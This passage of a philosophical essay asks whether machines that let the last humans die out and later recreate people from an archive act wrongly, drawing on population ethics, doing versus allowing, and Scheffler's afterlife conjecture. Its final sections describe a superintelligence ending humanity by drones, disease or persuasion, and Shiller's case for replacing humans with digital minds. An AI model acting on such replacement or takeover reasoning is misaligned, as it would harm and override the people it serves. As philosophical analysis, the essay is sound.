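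Large numbers could still outweigh this difference. Ten thousand people have strong interests in living, but the machines might offer to create ten billion later from an archive. McMahan therefore adds a constraint against harming or killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. The constraint could give way in extreme conditions, but he thinks it rules out replacing people in practice. However, it forbids killing and harming, so the machines might claim that it doesn't apply because they only let people die.

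Even on the total view, replacement makes sense only when the old life has to end for the new one to begin. A farmer with room for only one pig, for example, can't raise another until the first is gone. But the machines in the opening example have spare land and could have thawed embryos while the ten thousand were still alive. That would have produced more happiness than letting one population die before starting the next, so a strict follower of the total view should condemn the machines for waste.

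### Two worlds and an archive

Someone could agree that every death is a loss and still doubt that human extinction is a further loss. The philosopher Émile Torres tests this by imagining two worlds, one with 11 billion people and the other with 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, so a billion survive in the first world and humanity goes extinct in the second. Torres asks whether a man who caused both catastrophes would have done something worse in the second world.

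On the equivalence view he did not. The usual argument for that view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist.
2. Going extinct can be worse for people, because it can hurt them, frighten them and cut their lives short.
3. Being extinct is worse for nobody, because by then there is nobody.
4. So extinction is bad only as far as going extinct is bad.

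The same reasoning applies to wrongness if an act can be wrong only when it wrongs somebody.

Some people defend the third premise with the Greek philosopher Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us because we are never there to experience it. The blogger philosophersbeard applies this to the species in *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, concluding that an empty world would contain no one to notice or mind. But if people can be harmed only by what they experience, then killing someone painlessly in her sleep doesn't harm her either. An equivalence theorist who wants to condemn murder needs a different explanation of why it is wrong. The sleeping woman loses years she would otherwise have had, whereas someone who is never conceived loses nothing, because there is no such person.

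The first premise is more doubtful. Singer describes a society that keeps burning fossil fuels and leaves people several centuries later with much worse lives, though still worth living. The policy also affects who travels where and who meets whom, so different people are born. Nobody in those later centuries is worse off because of the policy, since they would never have existed under a cleaner one. Most of us still think the policy is bad, which suggests that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

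An equivalence theorist can concede this without accepting that an empty world is bad. The climate case involves a choice between two possible populations, whereas extinction involves a choice between a population and none. As McMahan points out, reasons to prefer better-off people to worse-off ones do not show that we have reason to create anyone at all.

Suppose that machines in the second world had an archive, and recreated a billion people a hundred years after the catastrophe. The 10 billion would still have died in the same pain and lost the same years. On the equivalence view, whether the machines have an archive makes no difference to how wrong the catastrophe is. The same is true of abandoning the last ten thousand. An archive could affect how wrong either is only through its effects on the living, for example if the machines take samples by force.

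The archive therefore does almost nothing to justify the machines. It cannot excuse them if the process of dying out wrongs people, and if no one is wronged, they need no excuse. Even on the view that extinction is a further loss beyond the deaths themselves, the archive can reduce only that further loss.

### Killing and letting die

The machines might reply that they did not kill anybody. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot illustrated it with a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. He may drive past one other person who needs rescue, although that person will die, but he may not reach the five by running over someone trapped on the road.

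In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, James Rachels (1975) argues that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He compares two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to hold him under if necessary. Rachels thinks Jones behaves no better than Smith. He suggests that we think killing is worse because most killers we hear about have terrible motives, while most people we hear about letting someone die are doctors acting out of kindness.

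The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several replies. Frances Kamm asks us to imagine that killing the culprit would bring the boy back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones, so the two cases are not equivalent. Scott Hill points out that Smith never had the option of letting the boy die. Hill thinks a third man who found his cousin already drowning and chose to hold him under would be worse than either Smith or Jones. Shelly Kagan questions the method itself, because a difference that has no effect in one pair of cases might matter a great deal in another.

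Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful for judging the machines. He distinguishes how much it takes to justify an act from how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. A householder's right to keep the police out is easier to override than her right to keep other citizens out, because the police can have good reasons to enter. But a police break-in without such a reason is at least as bad as a burglary. Similarly, a machine civilisation might need less reason to let people die than to kill them, but be just as much to blame if its reason was inadequate.

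In the mildest version of "allowing", where births fall to zero, nobody dies early, so the doctrine barely applies to the machines' conduct. Infertile couples who want children still have a complaint. The machines refuse to treat them, but freeze their cells to make people from them later. The machines cannot object that another child would be a burden, because they say they are willing to raise hundreds. Refusing someone a child is much less serious than letting her die, but the machines would need to explain why a couple's child should have to wait until both parents are dead.

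If the machines fail to deflect an asteroid, they let people die, which is easier to justify under the doctrine than sending the asteroid themselves. They might have a good reason if the attempt was very dangerous or would have left others to die. Having an archive is not such a reason. In a well-known case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Many philosophers think she may do it, because the five will otherwise die. Unlike the five, the people in an archive face no danger, and never making them would not kill them.

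Machines that seize the farmland kill people, which requires the strongest justification of all. They may argue that another group of machines would otherwise have taken it, so people would have starved anyway. The encyclopedia describes a similar case from Frances Howard-Snyder, in which Franz, a Gestapo officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done exactly the same. Franz still killed the prisoner, so asking whether humanity would have died out without the machines is only a rough guide to whether they killed it.

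The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, by making letting someone die look like killing them. In one of Kagan's examples, a new king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. If the king had never been born, his brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat. Yet the king let his brother die rather than killing him. So even if people would have been better off had machines never existed, that does not prove that the machines killed them.

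Stopping a long-standing service is harder to classify. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, discusses McMahan's account of removing barriers to harm. Roughly, a boy who holds back a flood with his finger and then gives up lets the flood happen, because the protection needed his continued effort. But a worker who seals a leaking pipe and removes the seal a year later does the harm, because the protection was complete. By this test, machines that stopped farming would let people starve, whereas machines that demolished a finished dam above a town would kill its inhabitants, even if the machines had built the dam.

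### Do the machines owe more than a bystander?

Unlike a stranger who passes a child drowning in a pond, the machines have a long history with people, and three parts of that history might increase what they owe.

Having been made by people may give the machines less of an obligation than it seems. We usually owe gratitude to those who did something for our sake, and most engineers would have built the machines to use or sell. The ten thousand did not build them either, so any debt for creation alone would be owed to people who had died centuries earlier, although those people would presumably have wanted their descendants looked after.

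The machines' dependence on human work gives the last people a better claim. The machines started with mines, power stations and scientific knowledge that people had produced, and they needed human technicians for generations. If those technicians kept them running, expecting the machines to look after their families later, the families have a claim like a pension. If people never gave up ownership of the land, food grown on it may already be partly theirs. These claims would weaken if the machines had rebuilt everything and paid people fairly for what they took over.

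It also matters how people came to need the machines. Parents who don't feed their child let her die rather than kill her, but nobody thinks this makes it a minor offence, because they brought someone into the world who could not feed herself. Machines that took over farming until nobody remembered how to do it would be in a similar position, even if people had asked them to take over. They would at least owe people enough time and teaching to become farmers again before the machines stopped farming.

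The machines are the only ones who can help, but that does not turn letting people die into killing them. If only one person can water a plant and she leaves it dry, she guarantees its death but still only allows it to die. Being the only possible rescuer does remove a common excuse. When thousands of people could give to famine relief, each can say that others should do their share. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels imagines a man who has a sandwich he doesn't need and lets a starving child in the same room die. The machines are closer to that man than to a distant donor, because they control all the food and medicine and could feed ten thousand people using a negligible share of their resources.

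### A last generation that chooses to be the last

The machines are harder to criticise if people freely stop having children. Suppose all ten thousand are fertile, but each decides, for their own reasons, not to have any. The machines grant every request for help and give everyone excellent care until they die of old age. Everyone also agrees to contribute to the archive.

An equivalence theorist would find nothing wrong with this, and many pro-extinctionists would welcome it. According to Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction*, the philosopher David Benatar thinks that refusing to have children is the only permissible way for humanity to end. Nearly all philosophical pessimists reject killing everyone, because it would cause the kind of suffering they want to prevent. So even people who think an empty world would be better could object to machines starving the ten thousand.

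The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But if it is a crime, the people who refuse commit it, and the machines could hardly force them to become parents. The machines could instead thaw embryos and raise the children themselves, without imposing on anyone's body. They could not treat the lack of a request from any living person as a decisive objection, because they intend to do the same thing after everyone is dead, when there will be nobody to ask.

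Whether the machines have wronged anyone then depends largely on how freely people chose. The machines control housing, medicine and probably most of the news, so they could make parenthood look miserable without forbidding it. People would also need to know how likely recreation was. Someone who gave up having children because the machines told her humanity would certainly return did not make an informed choice if the real chance was one in two. The machines would also have to keep fertility treatment available for anyone who changed her mind.

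Each person can consent only for herself. She can refuse medical treatment, let the machines freeze her cells or decide never to have children, but she cannot give up her neighbour's claim to be rescued. If 9,998 people were content to be the last generation and one couple wanted a baby, a majority vote would not entitle the machines to refuse to help the couple. Nor does consenting to the archive mean consenting to be left to die, just as signing an organ donor card does not mean refusing medical treatment.

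The last child born before people stopped having children never agreed to be the last, and she may spend her final years with only machines for company. It is hard to argue that any one adult wronged her, because each was free not to have a child, but together they left her in a position that most people would dread. If she asked the machines for younger companions and they had thousands of embryos in storage, a refusal would be hard to defend.

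### Living with nobody to follow

Even a last generation that lived comfortably might lose something important before it died. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He first imagines that you will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Most of us would be appalled, partly because everyone we loved would die too. To exclude that reason, he uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile and no one has recorded a birth for more than twenty-five years. In this infertility scenario, nobody need die early, but no new people will be born.

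Scheffler predicts that people in such a world would lose confidence in many of their activities and see less reason to continue them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture. Cancer researchers would have few future patients to help. Writers would lose their later readers, and people preserving a tradition would know that it was about to end. He suspects that even reading a novel or eating a good meal might mean less, because we think of a human life as part of a longer history. But he thinks relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably remain important.

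He concludes that we are less selfish than we might suppose, because in some respects the existence of strangers who have not been born matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone alive today will be dead fairly soon, and no government treats this as an emergency. The infertility scenario adds only that nobody else will be born, yet we would regard it as a catastrophe. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with philosophersbeard's claim that people care about their children and countries but not about the human species, though some of our distress at infertility would come from the end of those countries.

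The loss Scheffler describes falls on living people, so an equivalence theorist has to count it among the harms of going extinct. The machines could not prevent it just by providing good care. Scheffler finds it incredible that the youngest people would be content as long as robots looked after them in old age.

Scheffler acknowledges that his evidence is mainly a P. D. James novel and his own expectations. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both of Scheffler's scenarios. People might find enough worthwhile things to do in the present and still be right to mourn the absence of a future. A generation that chose to be the last could react differently from James's characters, who wanted children and could not have them. Scheffler doubts that it would help to grow up knowing that humanity was ending, but he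 does not discuss people who chose that ending.

A credible promise of recreation would restore some projects better than others. A composer could still write for an audience, even if no one heard the music for a century. A doctor's research might help recreated patients, unless the machines could easily have done it without her. Someone devoted to a tradition would have more reason to worry, because the new children would have to learn it from machines or recordings. A woman who hoped that her friends would remember her would gain almost nothing. Scheffler compares the future to a party that someone who leaves loved ones behind had to leave early, but in this case her loved ones would also be dead before the new people were created.

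The length of the gap might also affect how much comfort the promise gave. Scheffler notes that people are hardly troubled by the thought that humanity will end in billions of years, and suggests that we cannot fit such periods into our ordinary sense of what matters. For the same reason, a very distant return may not console us. A promise to recreate people in fifty years could mean much more to the last generation than a promise to do it in fifty thousand.

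Scheffler thinks being succeeded by a new species of nonhuman persons could console the last people a little, depending on what the species was like and how its history was related to ours. Machines that had learned from people and cared about human music would be more consoling successors than strangers from another planet. But the last people would have less reason to take comfort in machines that were refusing to help them.

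False reassurance about the future would not make up for losing it. Scheffler imagines a drug that makes people believe humanity will continue when it will not. Their work would seem worthwhile to them again, but he thinks we would regard them as mistaken, because we want later people to exist, not merely to believe that they will. If the machines promised to recreate people and never did, the composer might die happy, but she would have spent her last years writing for an audience that would never hear her work.

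## Is a gap in humanity's existence a loss if humanity returns?

Suppose the machines keep their promise to recreate people, but wait 1,000 years. An audience hears the composer's work, and a hundred children grow into a new population. Premise 4 of the preservation argument is that the thousand years without people were not a serious loss, or that what the machines did in that time outweighed the loss.

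About 132 million babies are born each year. At that rate, a 1,000-year gap could prevent about 132 billion births, more than the estimated 117 billion humans born so far. The archive could not hold these people, because they had not been conceived when the machines stopped collecting. A child due in the 500th year would have had about twenty generations of ancestors born during the gap, and they would not exist either.

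The figure assumes a population as large as today's, whereas the machines in the opening example let ten thousand people die out. If they had restored those people's fertility and the population had grown by 2 per cent a year, it would have taken nearly 700 years to reach today's size. Over the thousand years, there would have been about 55 billion births. The larger number makes the arithmetic simpler, and the arguments are the same with either.

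### Lives postponed and lives lost

On the total view, the missing people matter if their lives would have been good. But it doesn't matter when people live, so a gap that only moved 132 billion lives from one millennium to a later one would not be a loss. Whether the gap delays those lives or prevents them depends on what eventually brings humanity to an end.

Suppose the Earth will become uninhabitable in a million years, whatever anyone does. At today's birth rate, humanity without a gap would have

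$$132\ \text{million} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 132\ \text{trillion births}$$

and humanity with a gap would have

$$132\ \text{million} \times 999{,}000 \approx 131.9\ \text{trillion births}$$

The difference is 132 billion lives, or 0.1 per cent of the total, and nothing later replaces them.

Now suppose people depend on a mineral that they cannot recycle, and the Earth has enough of it for 132 trillion lives. If the machines leave it alone during the gap, the last human will be born a thousand years later than without the gap, but the total number of lives will be the same. The total will also be roughly the same if the main danger to humanity is other humans, for example through nuclear war, because that danger is absent during the gap. If people have a one-in-a-million chance of wiping themselves out each year, they will last about a million years on average from whenever they restart.

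On the longest timescales, a fixed deadline seems more realistic. The sun is getting brighter and will probably make the Earth too hot for people within about a billion years, and other stars use up their fuel whether or not people exist to use their energy. If humanity would otherwise have lasted until one of these deadlines, the lives people would have lived during the gap are lost.

The recreated population could try to make up the difference with about 132,000 extra births a year over the remaining 999,000 years, an increase of only 0.1 per cent. But if the Earth has room for those extra people, it would also have had room for them without a gap. A strict follower of the total view would therefore compare this history with an equally crowded one that had no gap, and would still count 132 billion fewer people in the history with the gap.

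Almost as many births could be forgone during regrowth as during the gap itself. A population that started with a hundred children and grew by 2 per cent a year would need about 920 years to reach 8.2 billion. With an annual birth rate of 3.5 per cent, about 14 billion people would be born in that time, compared with some 121 billion if humanity had never disappeared. The machines could avoid most of this loss by gestating millions of babies a year from the archive, but they would also have to raise the children.

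In 2003, Nick Bostrom estimated that a mature civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and support about 10²³ biological humans at once. Each second of delay would then mean losing roughly 10¹⁴ potential lives, and a delay of 1,000 years would mean losing about 3 × 10²⁴. But Bostrom argued that utilitarians should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it cut the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years.

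In the million-year example, the gap removes 0.1 per cent of humanity's future. If the machines used those centuries to make the world safer, and so raised humanity's chance of lasting the full period by more than about 0.1 percentage points, the gap would be better on the total view. But a 1 per cent chance that recreation would fail would mean an expected loss of about 1.3 trillion lives, ten times the loss from the gap. The machines would also have to explain why they couldn't make the world safer with people still in it.

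Derek Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only killing everyone ends all later history. Temporary extinction kills everyone but leaves most of that history possible, so on the total view its badness is closer to that of the 99 per cent war. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* describes an objection by Alexandrie and Eden, who point out that Parfit's comparison assumes the survivors' descendants would return to the same long-run numbers. The argument about temporary extinction needs the same assumption about the descendants of recreated people. If a hundred machine-raised children founded a society that settled permanently at one million people, most of the loss would come after the gap.

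Beckstead (2013) distinguishes speeding up development from changing the world's trajectory. A gap that only delayed everything by a thousand years would be a slowdown. But the machines would choose the first children's language, stories and teachers, which might affect people for the rest of the million years. If those choices made every later life 1 per cent worse, that would be about ten times as bad, on the total view, as losing the 132 billion.

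Other ways of adding up welfare give the missing people less weight. Beckstead considers views on which each additional life adds less value than the one before, so 132 billion lives would matter little to a history that already contained trillions. On the average view, leaving people out makes no difference if their lives would have been as good as the average for all of history. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that this view absurdly implies that adding one person in agony can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living but below average. He also describes pessimistic theories, such as negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. A negative utilitarian would consider the gap an improvement because it would prevent a thousand years of human suffering.

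The philosopher Owen Clifton, quoted by Queen's University, objects to the total view on the grounds that a dystopia could contain more happiness overall than a utopia if enough people lived in it. On the total view, losing a crowded, unjust millennium could therefore be worse than losing a better one with fewer people.

### People who were never conceived

A defender of the gap can instead argue that the missing people don't count. On a person-affecting view, the source of the first premise in the argument for the equivalence view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and none of the 132 billion missing people will ever exist. Glannon argues in *A world without us* that merely possible people have no interests, so the gap cannot deprive them of anything.

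The people born after the gap have no grounds to complain about it either. As in Singer's climate example, a different history would have produced different people, so nobody the machines made would have existed without the gap. A recreated woman might wish she had grandparents, but she couldn't expect to exist in a history without the gap. The gap could be worse only for people who were alive before it.

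The argument also removes a reason for ending the gap. If the missing people lose nothing by not existing, the people who could be made from the archive would lose nothing if the machines never made them. A machine civilisation that used this view to excuse a thousand years without people could also use it to excuse a million years, or throwing the archive away, as long as nobody had died counting on a return.

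Many people accept a milder idea, which the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. According to this intuition, adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome found it hard to state the idea consistently. Imagine three histories:

- **A:** nobody lives during the 1,000 years.
- **B:** 132 billion people live during it, and their lives are decent.
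- **C:** the same 132 billion live during it, and their lives are wonderful.

If adding people leaves a history exactly as good as before, then B and C are both as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. But C is better than B, because it is better for each of the 132 billion people and worse for nobody.

To avoid the contradiction, someone could claim that A is not better than B or C, not worse, and not precisely equal, just as being a good judge may be neither better nor worse than being a good clarinettist, even if the judge gets a small pay rise. Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because something neutral combined with something definitely bad can come out neutral overall. Suppose the last people lose a year of life when the machines let humanity die out. Losing a year is bad and the absence of later people is supposed to be neutral, so the two together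 ought to be bad. But if histories with and without later people are only roughly comparable, a harm as small as that lost year may not be enough to make one worse than the other.

Neutrality is also hard to reconcile with most people's view that it would be bad to create 132 billion people in constant pain, even though those people would not otherwise have had better lives. If we count possible suffering against creating people, we need a reason not to count possible happiness in favour of it. Philosophers have proposed several, but none is generally accepted, so the person-affecting defence of the gap rests on a disputed view.

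### Frick on humanity's final value

We might think humanity is worth keeping without wanting as many people as possible. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that the right response to humanity's final value, its value for its own sake, is to help it survive. Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, works of art and cultures, which we also value in this way (Fanciullo, 2024, *Why prevent human extinction?*).

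If people want humanity to last because they want more happy people, they should be equally pleased with trillions of people living at once and then dying out. Frick replies to this challenge that we can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. On the total view, the machines might make up for the missing 132 billion by doubling the population for a thousand years after the gap. On Frick's view, they would not, because a larger population does not make humanity last longer.

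Finneron-Burns objects that humanity cannot last unless people keep having children. She compares humanity to a forest, since anyone who wants a forest to survive must want new trees as the old ones die. We can extend her comparison to a gap in humanity's existence. Suppose a forester lets every tree die because she has a freezer full of seeds, and someone plants them a thousand years later. If the new trees make it the same forest, its value was suspended in the meantime. If they make a new forest, the old one's value was destroyed, even though an equally valuable one now stands on the same ground.

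In either case, the forester did not cherish the forest while she had it. On Frick's view, people should protect humanity's survival. A machine civilisation that lets humanity die out when it could easily have prevented this fails to do so, even if its archive works perfectly. Recreating people would bring back something valuable, but it would not show that the machines had valued it.

Fanciullo argues against counting any value of humanity on top of the welfare of its members. To apply his argument to the gap, suppose the machines could have kept humanity going for those thousand years, but only with lives just barely not worth living. Most people would probably prefer the gap, but they would prefer keeping humanity going if all the lives were barely worth living. Suppose, then, that the lives improve from the first level to the second one at a time. If only welfare matters, keeping humanity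 going becomes preferable when slightly more than 66 billion lives are good, because the good ones then outweigh the bad.

If humanity also has value in itself, some histories with more bad lives than good would be better than the gap, because humanity's value would make up for the suffering. Frick could avoid this conclusion by holding that humanity has this extra value only when its members' lives are good on balance, but Fanciullo thinks that restriction would be arbitrary.

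A defender of Frick might accept the earlier change, just as cities accept some inconvenience to keep their medieval streets. But residents can move to another street, while the people in the example would have to live entire lives slightly worse than no life at all. The objection suggests that humanity's final value has limited weight. The objection matters less here because the machines could give people good lives.

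### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett did not think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them. He still thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity had begun long projects it had not finished. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops this remark into a theory of why extinction would be bad.

Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value from progress-value. Art has perpetuation-value because it is good for people to go on making it, even though they are not working towards a final painting. Science also has a goal, a systematic understanding of nature, and coming closer to it has progress-value. Progress-value is limited because a project can be finished. If humanity completed every worthwhile project of this kind, Knutzen's theory would give no further reason to avoid extinction, though other theories might.

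Reaching a worthwhile goal could matter even if it made nobody happier. Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful for later people to learn how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if their welfare stayed the same. He considers the objection that history would then be like a chain of lights whose beautiful pattern is visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it. He has some sympathy with this, but replies that science is organised around something worth having, which the people taking part can understand and care about.

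A pause matters less on this theory than on most. Knutzen compares such projects to a relay race in which each runner carries the baton for a while and the whole team shares the win. It does not matter which people carry it. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, most biologists ignored it, and others took it up in 1900, after his death. A gap of 1,000 years would be far longer, but if the records survived and the new people could understand them, the gap would suspend the project rather than end it. Handfield likewise thinks that the value lies in the achievement, and that stretching progress over a longer period adds nothing.

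Some projects cannot be interrupted. In Halberstadt, Germany, an organ has been playing a piece by John Cage since 2001 and is due to continue until 2640. Even if the machines kept the air flowing, no people would be there to change the chords or gather to listen. A gap would also break any tradition that depends on one person teaching the next.

The machines might also complete humanity's unfinished projects during the gap. If they worked out the laws of nature in the 300th year, the recreated children could read the answers, but humans could no longer be the first to discover them. On Knutzen's relay model, that would still be a win for humanity if the machines counted as members of the team, though it would be harder to count them as members if they had let humanity die out.

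Fanciullo summarises a related argument by Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard that past people made sacrifices for later generations, and that we would wrong them by making those sacrifices pointless. If humanity returned, those sacrifices could regain some of their meaning. Parents who planted an oak wood for their descendants might still benefit people a thousand years later. But people who died to free their own country would have achieved less, because nobody from that country would be alive to enjoy the freedom. Knutzen is sceptical of reasons like these, and his own theory does not depend on them.

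### Keeping the particular things we have

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, best known for defending socialism, also defended a kind of conservatism. He had used the same eraser since becoming a lecturer and did not want to exchange it for a better one. His attachment to the eraser was personal, but he thought everyone has a reason to keep valuable things, such as paintings and old institutions, as the particular things they are. If we replaced every good thing whenever something slightly better came along, we would be caring only about how much value things have, not about the things themselves. Cohen accepted that other reasons can outweigh this one, and he would not have kept an unjust institution because it was old.

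In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups Cohen with Frick among philosophers who favour conserving valuable things that already exist, and notes that humanity can be one of those things. In the 1,000-year example, Cohen's conservative has no reason to regret the absence of the 132 billion missing people, because they never existed. On this view, the loss consists of the valuable things that existed when the gap began.

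Many existing valuable things could survive the gap intact. The machines could maintain Chartres Cathedral and the Louvre, perhaps better than people do now. But they could not preserve a village choir, a family's way of arguing at dinner or a friendship between two neighbours once the people were dead. The recreated people might later form a choir in the same village and sing from the same scores. Even if it were a better choir, Cohen's conservative would still regret the loss of the first one.

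After German forces destroyed most of Warsaw's Old Town in 1944, Poles rebuilt it with the help of eighteenth-century paintings. UNESCO added the reconstruction to its World Heritage List in 1980. People rightly admire the reconstruction, but few people would say it shows that the destruction was harmless.

The length of the gap hardly matters on Cohen's view. If everyone died on a Monday and the machines began gestating new people on the Tuesday, the choir and the friendship would be lost just as completely as after a gap of 1,000 years. Cohen's argument therefore explains better than the total view why a very short gap could still be a serious loss. On the total view, a one-day gap would do very little harm beyond the deaths themselves and the years of regrowth, but that view better explains why a long gap might be worse.

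### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that from an impersonal point of view it makes no obvious difference when humanity ends, because it will end sometime. Handfield quotes his claim that "the individual human tragedy of dying young has no obvious analogue" in the life of a species. Whether humanity is now in its childhood or its old age depends on how much longer it lasts. Lenman thinks we could call an early end tragic only if history had a goal it failed to reach, and he doubts many of us still believe in one.

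Handfield mostly agrees, and compares two possible histories. In one, a population the size of New York's lasts for a short time, while in the other, a population the size of Swindon, a much smaller English town, lasts far longer. The same number of people live in total in each history, and every life in one matches an equally good life in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history. If the dates of people's lives don't matter, a gap that only moved lives to a later date would not matter either.

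Lenman's view is less of a threat to the total view than it might seem, because a later end usually means more people, and the total view is an answer to whether that is better. Knutzen replies differently, arguing that even if history has no built-in purpose, an early end is regrettable as long as people have left worthwhile projects unfinished.

Handfield adds a reply based on the people who would be alive at the end. Lenman himself compares their dismay to that of a couple who had planned to have children and find they cannot. Handfield represents the welfare of a generation *i* as

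$$w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)$$

where *pᵢ* stands for the private goods it enjoys in its own lifetime, such as pleasure, and *sᵢ(n)* for the goods it shares with later generations, such as the success of projects that they continue. The number of generations is *n*. Postponing the end benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, because their projects continue. Some later generation will then be last instead, but it is no worse off than it would have been, because otherwise it would not have existed. So although extinction has to happen to somebody, reasons based on harm to particular people tend to favour putting it off.

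Temporary extinction makes matters worse in one respect that Lenman's argument does not cover. With a gap, humanity has two last generations instead of one, because one dies before the gap and another at humanity's final end. Lenman can say that the timing of a misfortune that must happen once does not matter, but the machines would make it happen an extra time.

The first of these generations would be in a slightly different position from the second because it could hope for successors. Handfield suggests that shared goods depend on cultural continuity, so similar achievements by unrelated aliens would do nothing for us, and adds that a fuller model could give closer relations more weight. People recreated from an archive would fall somewhere between grandchildren and aliens. How much they could add to the last generation's welfare would depend on how much of its culture the machines had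 kept alive and, as Scheffler's work suggests, on how long the gap lasted.

### Extinction by superintelligence, followed by a return

In 2025 Émile Torres applied the three families of views about extinction to a superintelligence that ends humanity. In Torres's scenarios, it might attack with drones and engineered diseases, kill everyone instantly and painlessly, or persuade people to stop having children, so that humanity disappears over about 120 years.

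As with the machines that let people die out, an equivalence theorist would judge the superintelligence only by its method, and most pro-extinctionists would condemn the killing but not the empty world that followed. A further-loss theorist would object even if the extinction were peaceful, because there would be no more happiness, art, science or moral choice.

Torres illustrates the disagreement by plotting how bad a catastrophe is against the share of people it kills. On all three views, the badness rises as more people die. At 100 per cent, it levels off on the equivalence view, jumps on the further-loss view and falls on the pro-extinctionist view. The further-loss verdict changes under Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, which would include the superintelligence itself. The superintelligence would then have committed a terrible mass killing without making humanity extinct.

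Torres does not discuss a superintelligence that brings people back, so the following application to a 1,000-year gap is not Torres's own. For an equivalence theorist, the return matters only if a believable promise of it comforts people beforehand. Torres thinks people who know that humanity is ending may suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not. Such a promise could relieve some of that suffering.

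A further-loss theorist has to separate the temporary losses from the permanent ones. The absence of friendship and laughter would last only as long as the gap. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would make all past people die a "second death", because nobody would be left to remember them. A recreated child who read their diaries could partly undo that. But the 132 billion lives would be a permanent loss if humanity faced a fixed end date, and so would any tradition that needed an unbroken line of people. On this view, even a peaceful extinction followed by a return would therefore be bad, though usually much less bad than a final one.

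Pro-extinctionists would think humanity's return needs justifying, rather than the gap. If machines thawed human embryos after a thousand years, human suffering would begin again. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, would count each birth as a new wrong. Someone who wanted humans gone only to protect forests and wild animals might accept a few thousand recreated people who did little damage to the land. Benatar could not, because his objection applies however few people are born.

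## Could a world of machines without people be good enough, or better?

The machines would still be on Earth during the 1,000-year gap without people. If they are conscious and enjoy their lives, those centuries could contain more happiness than the 132 billion missing human lives would have. The land and energy that keep one person alive might support many machine minds, or fewer minds with much better lives than ours. Premise 4 allows what the machines do in the gap to outweigh the loss, and their own happiness is probably the best thing they could offer.

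### More and better lives from the same resources

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the most direct argument for replacing people. Most of us accept that we should not make ourselves slightly richer if doing so would leave later generations much worse off, even if our choice also changes who is born. Shiller thinks we should then also accept that if we can make later generations much better off by giving up a little ourselves, we should do it. As in Singer's climate example, neither choice makes any particular future person better or worse off, so we can only compare how well off the two possible populations would be. If that difference in welfare is a reason not to choose the worse-off population, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be a reason to choose the better-off one.

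The better-off population might be artificial. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including the capacity for love and joy. He also assumes that they will find it fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy. Medicine might one day free humans from these things too, but he thinks starting from scratch would be easier, and human bodies would still need farmland. He concludes that once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction so that our resources can go to them.

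Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* why the difference could be enormous. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might qualify because it needs few resources to run, is easy to copy or can think thousands of times faster than a person. Evolution may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having children, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Engineers could design a digital mind without that imbalance, so it might also feel better than we do.

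In one illustration, the energy that sustains a person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, so the energy used by the last ten thousand people would support 1.2 million digital minds. The ratio is hypothetical, since nobody knows how much energy such minds would need.

Shiller's conclusion is gentler than it sounds. He rejects forced replacement and suicide, and he would not stop anyone from having children. Humanity could shrink over several generations, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He also allows that people might keep "a token number" of humans alive for diversity. Ten thousand people would be a token number by almost any standard, so machines that accepted all of Shiller's reasoning could still have treated the infertile couples in the opening example.

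### Does all value end with humanity?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes the more limited claim that human extinction caused by AI would not remove all value from the future if the AI went on to build a civilisation with moral value. It would still be a devastating tragedy for the people who died. People who want to slow AI down for the sake of the far future often treat extinction caused by AI like extinction caused by an asteroid, but Barnett points out that a large enough asteroid would end civilisation as well as humanity. He suspects that many people who treat the two cases alike are simply favouring their own species.

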